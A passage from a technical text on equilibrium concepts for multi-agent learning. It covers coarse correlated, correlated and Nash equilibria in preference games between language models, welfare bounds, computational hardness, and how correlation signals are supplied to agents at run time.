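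An agent's influence $s_v$ is the share of time a random walk spends at $v$ if it moves from each agent to the others in proportion to the attention weights. In Vojnović's example, a central agent has influence 0.25 and two others have 0.375 each. The central agent assigns rewards of 6, 0 and 0.3 to three responses, and the other two each assign 0, 1 and 0.5. All temperatures are equal.

| Reference | Challenger | Outcome |
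|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Each agent optimises alone, and they disagree |
| Averaged | Fixed | All choose response 1 |
| Fixed | Averaged | Each settles on its own mixture, and they disagree |
| Averaged | Averaged | All choose response 2 |

With an averaged reference and a fixed challenger, the agents maximise the sum of rewards weighted by $s_v/\beta_v$. Here response 1 scores $0.25 \times 6 = 1.5$ and response 2 scores $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$. Response 1 wins because the scores are rewards. If they were win rates against an even mixture of the three responses, they could not exceed 1, and response 2 would win by 0.54 to 0.49. Vojnović tried the weighted rule on three language models, each trained for a different quality of a response. In both configurations tested, the models arrived at the response the rule predicts.

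When the reference and the challenger are both averages, only win rates matter. The central agent almost always prefers response 1 to response 2, but the others prefer response 2 in 73% of comparisons. When the agents' preferences are weighted by influence, response 2 wins 55% of the time.

The combined rule resembles the self-play above. The averaged reference is a weighted geometric mean of the observed policies. Let $g_t$ be the geometric mean of all the agents' policies, weighted by influence. Multiplying their updates together with the same weights gives

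$$g_{t+1}(y) \propto g_t(y)\,\exp\left(\sum_v \frac{s_v}{\beta_v}\,P_v(y\succ\mathcal C_{v,t})\right),$$

because the influence weights do not change when attention passes them round the network. This is nearly a Hedge step on the combined preferences, and would be exactly one if every agent's challenger were $g_t$. Vojnović proves that the average of $g_t$ over the rounds is, up to a bounded error, a Nash strategy of the two-player game whose payoffs are the weighted win rates.

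As with Hedge, the guarantee applies to the average and need not hold in any single round. If one response beats every other in the weighted comparisons, policies that start close enough to it converge to it. If strict preferences form a cycle, no single response has this property. Suppose the three groups from the opening example were agents with influence 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 and equal temperatures. Their weighted preferences would form the cycle in the first table, and the mixture of 35%, 35% and 30% might appear only as an average over many rounds, without any agent ever using it.

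The equilibrium is also defined for the agents' combined preferences, so an individual agent may not be doing as well as it could by its own preferences. An agent's weight is its influence divided by its temperature, so halving its temperature doubles its weight relative to the others. An agent with faulty or manipulated preferences shifts the result in proportion to its influence, which can remain large however many agents there are.

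## What each target permits, and what it takes to run it

Both equilibrium conditions limit how much an agent could gain by leaving the joint policy. They only indirectly restrict what the agents do while following it, and the CCE condition allows more joint policies than the Nash condition. This difference hardly matters in constant-sum preference games between language models, because both targets lead to the same behaviour. In other games, a designer who accepts a CCE should check which actions it recommends, how well the agents do under it, and whether they can still follow it once deployed.

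### Dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the other agents do. An agent never has a reason to choose such an action, but a CCE can still give it positive probability. The table gives agent 1's payoffs in a two-agent game, and agent 2's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
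|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Playing A earns more than playing C, whatever the other agent plays. Suppose both agents receive the same signal to play A, B or C, each a third of the time. Following it earns $(1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.83$. Committing to A earns 0.67, committing to B earns 0.33, and committing to C loses 0.5, so the signal is a CCE. An agent can avoid C only by ignoring the signal entirely, and then it no longer matches the other agent on A and B. Even a signal for both to play B 1/3 of the time and C 2/3 of the time is a CCE, though only just.

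No Nash equilibrium or correlated equilibrium can use C, because an agent told to play it would gain at least 0.5 by playing A instead.

*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that a CCE can even consist entirely of dominated actions. In its example, two agents each get 1 if they match, and each of the two options has an inferior copy that gives $\varepsilon$ less. If a shared coin toss assigns both agents the same inferior copy, each gets $1-\varepsilon$. An agent who instead commits to either of the better versions gets 1/2 on average, because the other agent matches it only half the time. The coin toss is therefore a CCE for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2.

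They also describe a common-payoff game with a single Nash equilibrium and a worse CCE. The following payoffs, which both agents receive, have the same structure.

| Common payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

B always yields more than C, and once both agents rule out C, A always yields more than B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to play A, which yields 5. Randomising equally among the three outcomes where both agents play the same action yields 3 on average. An agent that commits to A or B instead also gets 3, so this is a CCE, even though it loses 40% of the achievable payoff. A team can avoid this loss by directly maximising its common payoff, but may incur it if it accepts any CCE.

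Hedge would not settle on either of these policies. In the first game, C's total payoff falls at least 0.5 further behind A's each round. With a step size of 0.04, the ratio of C's probability to A's therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 22,000 every 500 rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that, in two-agent games, a broad class of regret minimisers eventually abandons dominated actions, and that exponential weights, the family that includes Hedge, does too.

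A linear program can return a CCE that uses dominated actions, since it picks whichever CCE best fits its objective. The designer can delete dominated actions before solving it. If every estimated payoff is accurate to within $\delta$, deleting an action is safe when some other action's estimated payoff is more than $2\delta$ higher against every combination of the other agents' actions.

### How good or bad a CCE can be

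In Chicken, the Nash equilibria have total payoffs between 9 and 9.33, and the best CCE has 10.5. In the worst CCE, the agents crash one time in five, and otherwise a coin toss decides which one dares. Each agent earns $0.4 \cdot 2 + 0.4 \cdot 7 = 3.6$. An agent that committed to yielding would also earn 3.6, and one that committed to daring would earn 2.8, so neither agent gains by committing to one action. The total payoff is 7.2, lower than in any Nash equilibrium.

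In some games, a designer can bound the loss without knowing which CCE the agents will reach. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a game smooth if the following holds for suitable numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Let $W(a)$ be the total payoff of joint action $a$, and $a^*$ the joint action with the highest total. Then for every $a$,

$$\sum_i u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \ge \lambda W(a^*) - \mu W(a).$$

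The left side adds up what each agent would earn if it alone switched to its part of the best joint action. Under a CCE $p$, no agent gains by committing to that part, so the expected total $W(p)$ is at least the average of the left side. Combining the two inequalities gives $W(p) \ge \lambda W(a^*) - \mu W(p)$. For an approximate CCE, the possible gains have to come off, and the result is

$$W(p) \ge \frac{\lambda W(a^*) - \mathrm{Gap}(p)}{1+\mu}.$$

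*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* also notes that if agents can gain only a little by deviating, such bounds weaken only in proportion to that gain. The right measure is the sum of the agents' gains, including any negative ones.

Chicken satisfies the condition with $\lambda = 1/3$ and $\mu = -4/9$. The left side is 12 when both agents yield, 8 when one dares and 4 when they crash, and the right side is 9.33, 8 and 4 respectively. Every CCE therefore has a total payoff of at least $0.6 \cdot 12 = 7.2$, and the worst CCE has exactly this total.

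The same argument covers whole classes of games. Roughgarden considers agents that choose routes whose delay rises linearly with the number of users. The total delay in any CCE is at most 5/2 times the lowest possible. In a class that includes firms choosing where to build facilities, every CCE achieves at least half the best possible value. Pure Nash equilibria have the same worst-case bounds in both classes, so accepting a CCE instead of a pure Nash equilibrium doesn't weaken the guarantee.

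In some games, the worst-case guarantee depends on the type of equilibrium. When each agent picks one of several parallel links with linear costs, the cost of a pure Nash equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum, but mixed Nash equilibria and CCEs can exceed that bound. Garrido-Merchán lists a smoothness theory for games with several steps as an open problem. Verifying smoothness directly also requires the payoffs of every joint action, which unilateral coverage does not supply. The smoothness condition is therefore most useful when the designer already knows what type of game the agents are playing.

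### Choosing among the equilibria

In a game small enough for the linear program, the designer can add an objective and get the best CCE by that criterion. With many agents, this can be intractable even though finding some CCE is easy. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proves that finding a CCE with a higher total payoff than the worst one is NP-hard in games with a succinct description, meaning a short input from which a program can compute any payoff. A learned reward model is such a description. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method, including self-play with regret minimisers, can guarantee an improvement on the worst CCE in all succinctly described games.

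The proof starts from a game with $n$ agents in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any joint action reaches a given total payoff $M$. It then builds a new game in which the agents split the original game's total payoff equally, but each agent may instead opt out. An agent that opts out alone gets $M/n$. If several opt out, each of them gets a smaller amount. In both cases, the agents that stay in get nothing.

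Everyone opting out is a Nash equilibrium of the new game and also its worst CCE. Any better CCE must use some joint actions from the original game. For the agents to prefer it to opting out, those joint actions must reach a total of $M$ on average, so at least one must reach $M$. Conversely, if some joint action reaches $M$, the best one is a Nash equilibrium of the new game. Finding a better CCE therefore answers the original hard question.

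The result also holds for approximate CCEs, for correlated equilibria, and when the aim is to raise the payoff of the worst-off agent. It holds even in potential games, where agents can reach a pure Nash equilibrium by switching actions one at a time. Barman and Ligett do find an efficient way to compute an approximate correlated equilibrium with a nearly optimal total payoff in aggregative games, where an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total traffic on a few roads. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) gives a different exception. Certain regret minimisers can also reach Nash equilibria when one can prove by a smoothness argument that every equilibrium is fully efficient.

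In *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026) give the choice to a moderator, whose criterion may differ from the agents' own. A mean field game is the limit of a game with very many interchangeable agents, each responding to the distribution of the whole population. Their algorithm searches for a policy that minimises the moderator's cost plus a penalty for regret. Each round, it adjusts the policy, then raises the penalty if an agent would still gain by ignoring the recommendations. After $N$ rounds, the error of the averaged solution is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$.

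A neural-network version of the algorithm was tested on a game about cutting emissions. When the moderator maximised the agents' payoff, the average cumulative reduction at the end was about 1.8. When it maximised the reduction instead, the reduction was larger and the agents' payoff was lower. In a second example, where the Nash equilibrium was already the best joint behaviour, the algorithm learned to send almost no random signal. The convergence proof does not cover the neural-network version, and the method assumes the payoffs are known.

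When payoffs are learned, the data may also barely cover the preferred equilibrium. In the earlier example of Chicken with payoff intervals, the policy in which only agent 1 dares has an estimated gap of 0.8. The signal with the highest total has an estimated gap of 3.2, because it also uses the poorly covered outcome in which only agent 2 dares. A designer who wants that signal needs either more comparisons of this outcome or a higher tolerance for error.

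### Who sets the criterion

Comparisons record what each agent prefers, but not how to weigh one agent's interests against another's. Usually the operator decides that, or the agents' owners agree on it. Using the sum of the learned rewards is also such a decision, because the scale of each agent's rewards depends on how noisy its labels are assumed to be.

Suppose the learner assumes that agent 1's labels in Chicken are noisier and so doubles agent 1's fitted rewards, even though neither agent's preferences have changed. The signal with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 now has a total reward of $10.5 + 5.25 = 15.75$. The policy in which agent 1 always dares has a total of $14 + 2 = 16$, so the linear program switches to that policy, which gives agent 2 its lowest equilibrium payoff.

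Pareto optimality does not depend on these scales. It rules out a policy only if another would make one agent better off without making any other worse off. That leaves too many candidates, since among the CCEs of Chicken it permits the signal and both pure equilibria. Maximising the product of the agents' gains over an agreed fallback is more decisive. Doubling one agent's rewards doubles every such product, so the same policy still has the largest. If the fallback is the mixed Nash equilibrium, this rule selects the signal under either scale.

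Agreeing on a fallback also requires judgement. Garrido-Merchán points out that, by a classic impossibility theorem, any rule for combining several rankings into one must violate at least one of five reasonable-sounding conditions. An operator can at least state which rule it used and report each agent's payoff separately.

### Supplying the signal

A correlated policy works only if each agent receives a signal at run time that indicates its part. Without the signal, each agent in the earlier Chicken example could raise its payoff from 5.06 to 5.25 by always daring, and if both did so they would crash every time. A designer can check for this problem before deployment by removing the signal and computing the Nash gap of the resulting independent policies.

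A common random seed can supply the signal. In a version Garrido-Merchán describes, every agent reads the same random number, a lookup table converts it into a joint action, and each agent receives only its own part. The agents need not exchange messages, but they must stay synchronized. If one agent's counter is off by one and the draws are independent, the result is the same as having no signal. A fixed schedule can do worse than that. If the agents take turns daring and one loses count, they alternate between both yielding and both daring, and each earns 3 on average instead of 4.5.

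Secrecy is harder to maintain with a seed, because an agent that can read the whole table knows what everyone else will do. When the signal with the highest total payoff tells both agents to yield, that agent would dare and earn 7 instead of 6. If agents can do this, each joint action in the table has to be a pure Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, this leaves only lotteries over who dares, with a total payoff of 9.

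A coordinator can keep the table private and send each agent only its own part. Fang and colleagues have in mind routing apps that guide drivers in much this way. The coordinator needs a working private channel to every agent at the moment of decision. If messages fail, the agents need a fallback, and some may not know that they need it. Suppose the fallback is the mixed Nash equilibrium and only agent 1's message arrives. If that message is "dare", the agents crash one time in three, because agent 2 is now randomising.

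The agents also have to trust the coordinator to draw from the announced distribution. In the Chicken example, each agent should hear "dare" a quarter of the time. If the coordinator is honest, an agent has only a 0.3% chance of going 20 rounds without hearing it, so an agent can detect strong favouritism by counting its messages. A slight bias would take much longer to detect.

When the policy comes from regret minimisation or V-learning, the agents can store their past policies and use a shared seed to choose among them. An agent that reads the seed learns the others' policies for the chosen round, but not the actions they will draw. All agents must keep matching archives, because if one owner retrains an agent or deletes old versions, the same seed selects policies that were not learned together.

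| Source of the signal | What an agent can find out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Common seed and table | The whole joint action, unless the software hides it | Counters drift apart, or an agent reads the table |
| Coordinator | Its own recommendation | Messages get lost, or the draws are biased |
| Stored policies and a seed | The others' policies for the chosen round | Archives no longer match |
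| Public event, such as a traffic light | Whatever the event tells everyone | Agents observe different things |

A Nash equilibrium needs none of this at run time, but the agents must still hold policies from the same equilibrium. If agent 1 learned to dare in one training run and agent 2 learned to dare in another, they crash every time they meet. Garrido-Merchán recommends testing cooperative systems with cross-play, which means pairing agents from different training runs. The same test would expose this mismatch. The problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

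According to Garrido-Merchán, nobody has yet found a target for general multi-step games that independent learners can reach, that runs without shared randomness, and that is worth aiming for. One possibility is a correlated equilibrium that uses the public history of play as its signal.

### Agents that react to their recommendation

The CCE condition suits agents that commit before they see the signal. An owner might sign a car up for a routing service for a day and install software that follows the service's instructions. The condition is too weak if the software can read each instruction before deciding whether to follow it.

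In a traffic example adapted from Roughgarden, four drivers choose among six roads, numbered 0 to 5, and each driver's delay equals the number of cars on their road. A signal selects either the even or the odd roads, then sends two drivers to one of the three selected roads and one driver to each of the other two. A driver who follows the signal has an average delay of 1.5, and so does a driver who commits to any one road, so the signal is a CCE. But a driver told to take road 2 knows that road 3 is empty and can cut their delay to 1 by moving there. If all four drivers move to the next road for this reason, they are as crowded as before.

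A correlated equilibrium rules out such deviations. Its linear program has an inequality for every pair of recommended and alternative actions, so five agents with ten actions each need 450 inequalities, compared with 50 for a CCE. The program is still easy to solve, but the agents may be worse off than under a CCE. In the three-by-three game that Forges and Ray reproduce, the only correlated equilibrium gives each agent a payoff of 3, while a CCE gives each 4. In the Chicken variant with a detour, the learner also needs more data than for a CCE, because it can no longer leave one outcome unexplored.

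Self-play can reach a correlated equilibrium if every agent keeps its swap regret low. In the notation used earlier for regret,

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}_i(T) = \max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a_i} x_i^t(a_i)\bigl[u_i^t(\phi(a_i)) - u_i^t(a_i)\bigr],$$

where $\phi$ assigns a replacement to each action. Ordinary regret allows only replacements that send every action to the same alternative. If each agent's average swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ from the average joint play by reacting to its recommendations.

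Garrido-Merchán credits Blum and Mansour with a general way to turn a method for reducing ordinary regret into one for reducing swap regret. Their conversion runs one copy of the method for each action, and each copy learns what the agent should have done when it played that action. With $A$ actions, this takes roughly $A$ times as many rounds. For ten actions and a regret target of 0.01, the number of rounds rises from about 11,500 to about 115,000.

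In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein and, in a separate paper, Dagan and co-authors found methods whose number of rounds grows far more slowly with $A$. As Li and colleagues describe Peng and Rubinstein's version, it runs several copies of Hedge side by side. Some copies update often and others only after long intervals, and the agent plays an even mixture of them. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the guarantee takes

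$$T = \left(\frac{16\ln A}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{2/\varepsilon}$$

rounds. The dependence on $A$ is only logarithmic, but $\varepsilon$ now appears in the exponent. With ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $10^{71}$ rounds, compared with about 1,200 for the older approach. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which is half the payoff range, the newer bound is smaller only above roughly 140 billion actions. Its practical value would be in games with enormous action sets, such as all the responses a language model could give.

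Li and colleagues (2025) give quantum algorithms that find correlated equilibria and CCEs with fewer payoff queries. With $n$ agents, the dependence on the number of actions $A$ falls from $nA$ to $n\sqrt A$. For correlated equilibria, the query count still grows very rapidly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, while for CCEs it grows only as $1/\varepsilon^{2.5}$. The 2026 constant-regret bounds described earlier are for ordinary regret, so by themselves they lead only to a CCE.

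In games with several steps, an agent might also follow the signal for a while and then stop. A CCE from the backward pass protects against this because it uses a fresh draw at each step. If a single draw fixes the whole run, an agent can learn from its first recommendation what the others will do later, and the CCE condition does not rule out using that knowledge.

### Groups of agents

All three equilibrium conditions cover deviations by only one agent at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. An agent that defects alone earns 5, and the other earns nothing. An agent always earns more by defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only correlated equilibrium and the only CCE. But each agent would gain 2 if both switched to cooperation.

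A stronger target would require that no group can commit to a joint deviation that benefits all its members. The 2013 paper *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* calls the correlated version a strong coarse correlated equilibrium and uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that such an equilibrium need not exist, so no learning rule can reach one in every game.

Cooperation between the two agents in this example is harmless, but a group can also gain at the expense of the agents outside it. The gap does not measure this, and unilateral coverage leaves out the data needed to check for it. With five agents, ten actions each and a deterministic equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires 46 joint actions. Covering every deviation by a pair would require another 810.

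If the designer knows which agents belong together, for example because they have the same owner, the designer can treat them as a single agent that chooses their actions jointly. Two agents with ten actions each become one agent with 100, and either target then rules out gains from their joint deviations. This approach requires a single set of preferences for the merged agent, and it doesn't cover groups that form after deployment.

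### Conditions that favour each target

| Condition | Target it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot receive a shared signal at run time | Nash | A CCE can become unstable without its signal |
| Agents commit before hearing a reliable signal | CCE | It is easier to compute and can pay more than any Nash equilibrium |
| Agents can react to their own recommendation | Correlated equilibrium, or Nash | A CCE does not rule out these deviations |
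| Agents can read everyone's recommendations | Nash, or a public lottery over Nash equilibria | Knowing the others' actions creates new ways to gain |
| Many agents with unrelated interests | CCE | No efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in general |
| Two-player zero-sum game | Either | Independent play from a CCE's marginals is a Nash equilibrium |
| All agents share one payoff | Nash, by maximising that payoff | An arbitrary CCE can be worse |
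| Small game and an agreed criterion | CCE | A linear program can find the best one for a linear criterion |
| Dominated actions would be unacceptable | Nash or correlated equilibrium | A CCE may use them unless the designer deletes them first |
| Data cover a CCE but no Nash equilibrium | CCE | The learner can verify it without the missing outcomes |
| Several agents may act as a group | Neither, unless the designer merges them | Both conditions consider only single deviations |
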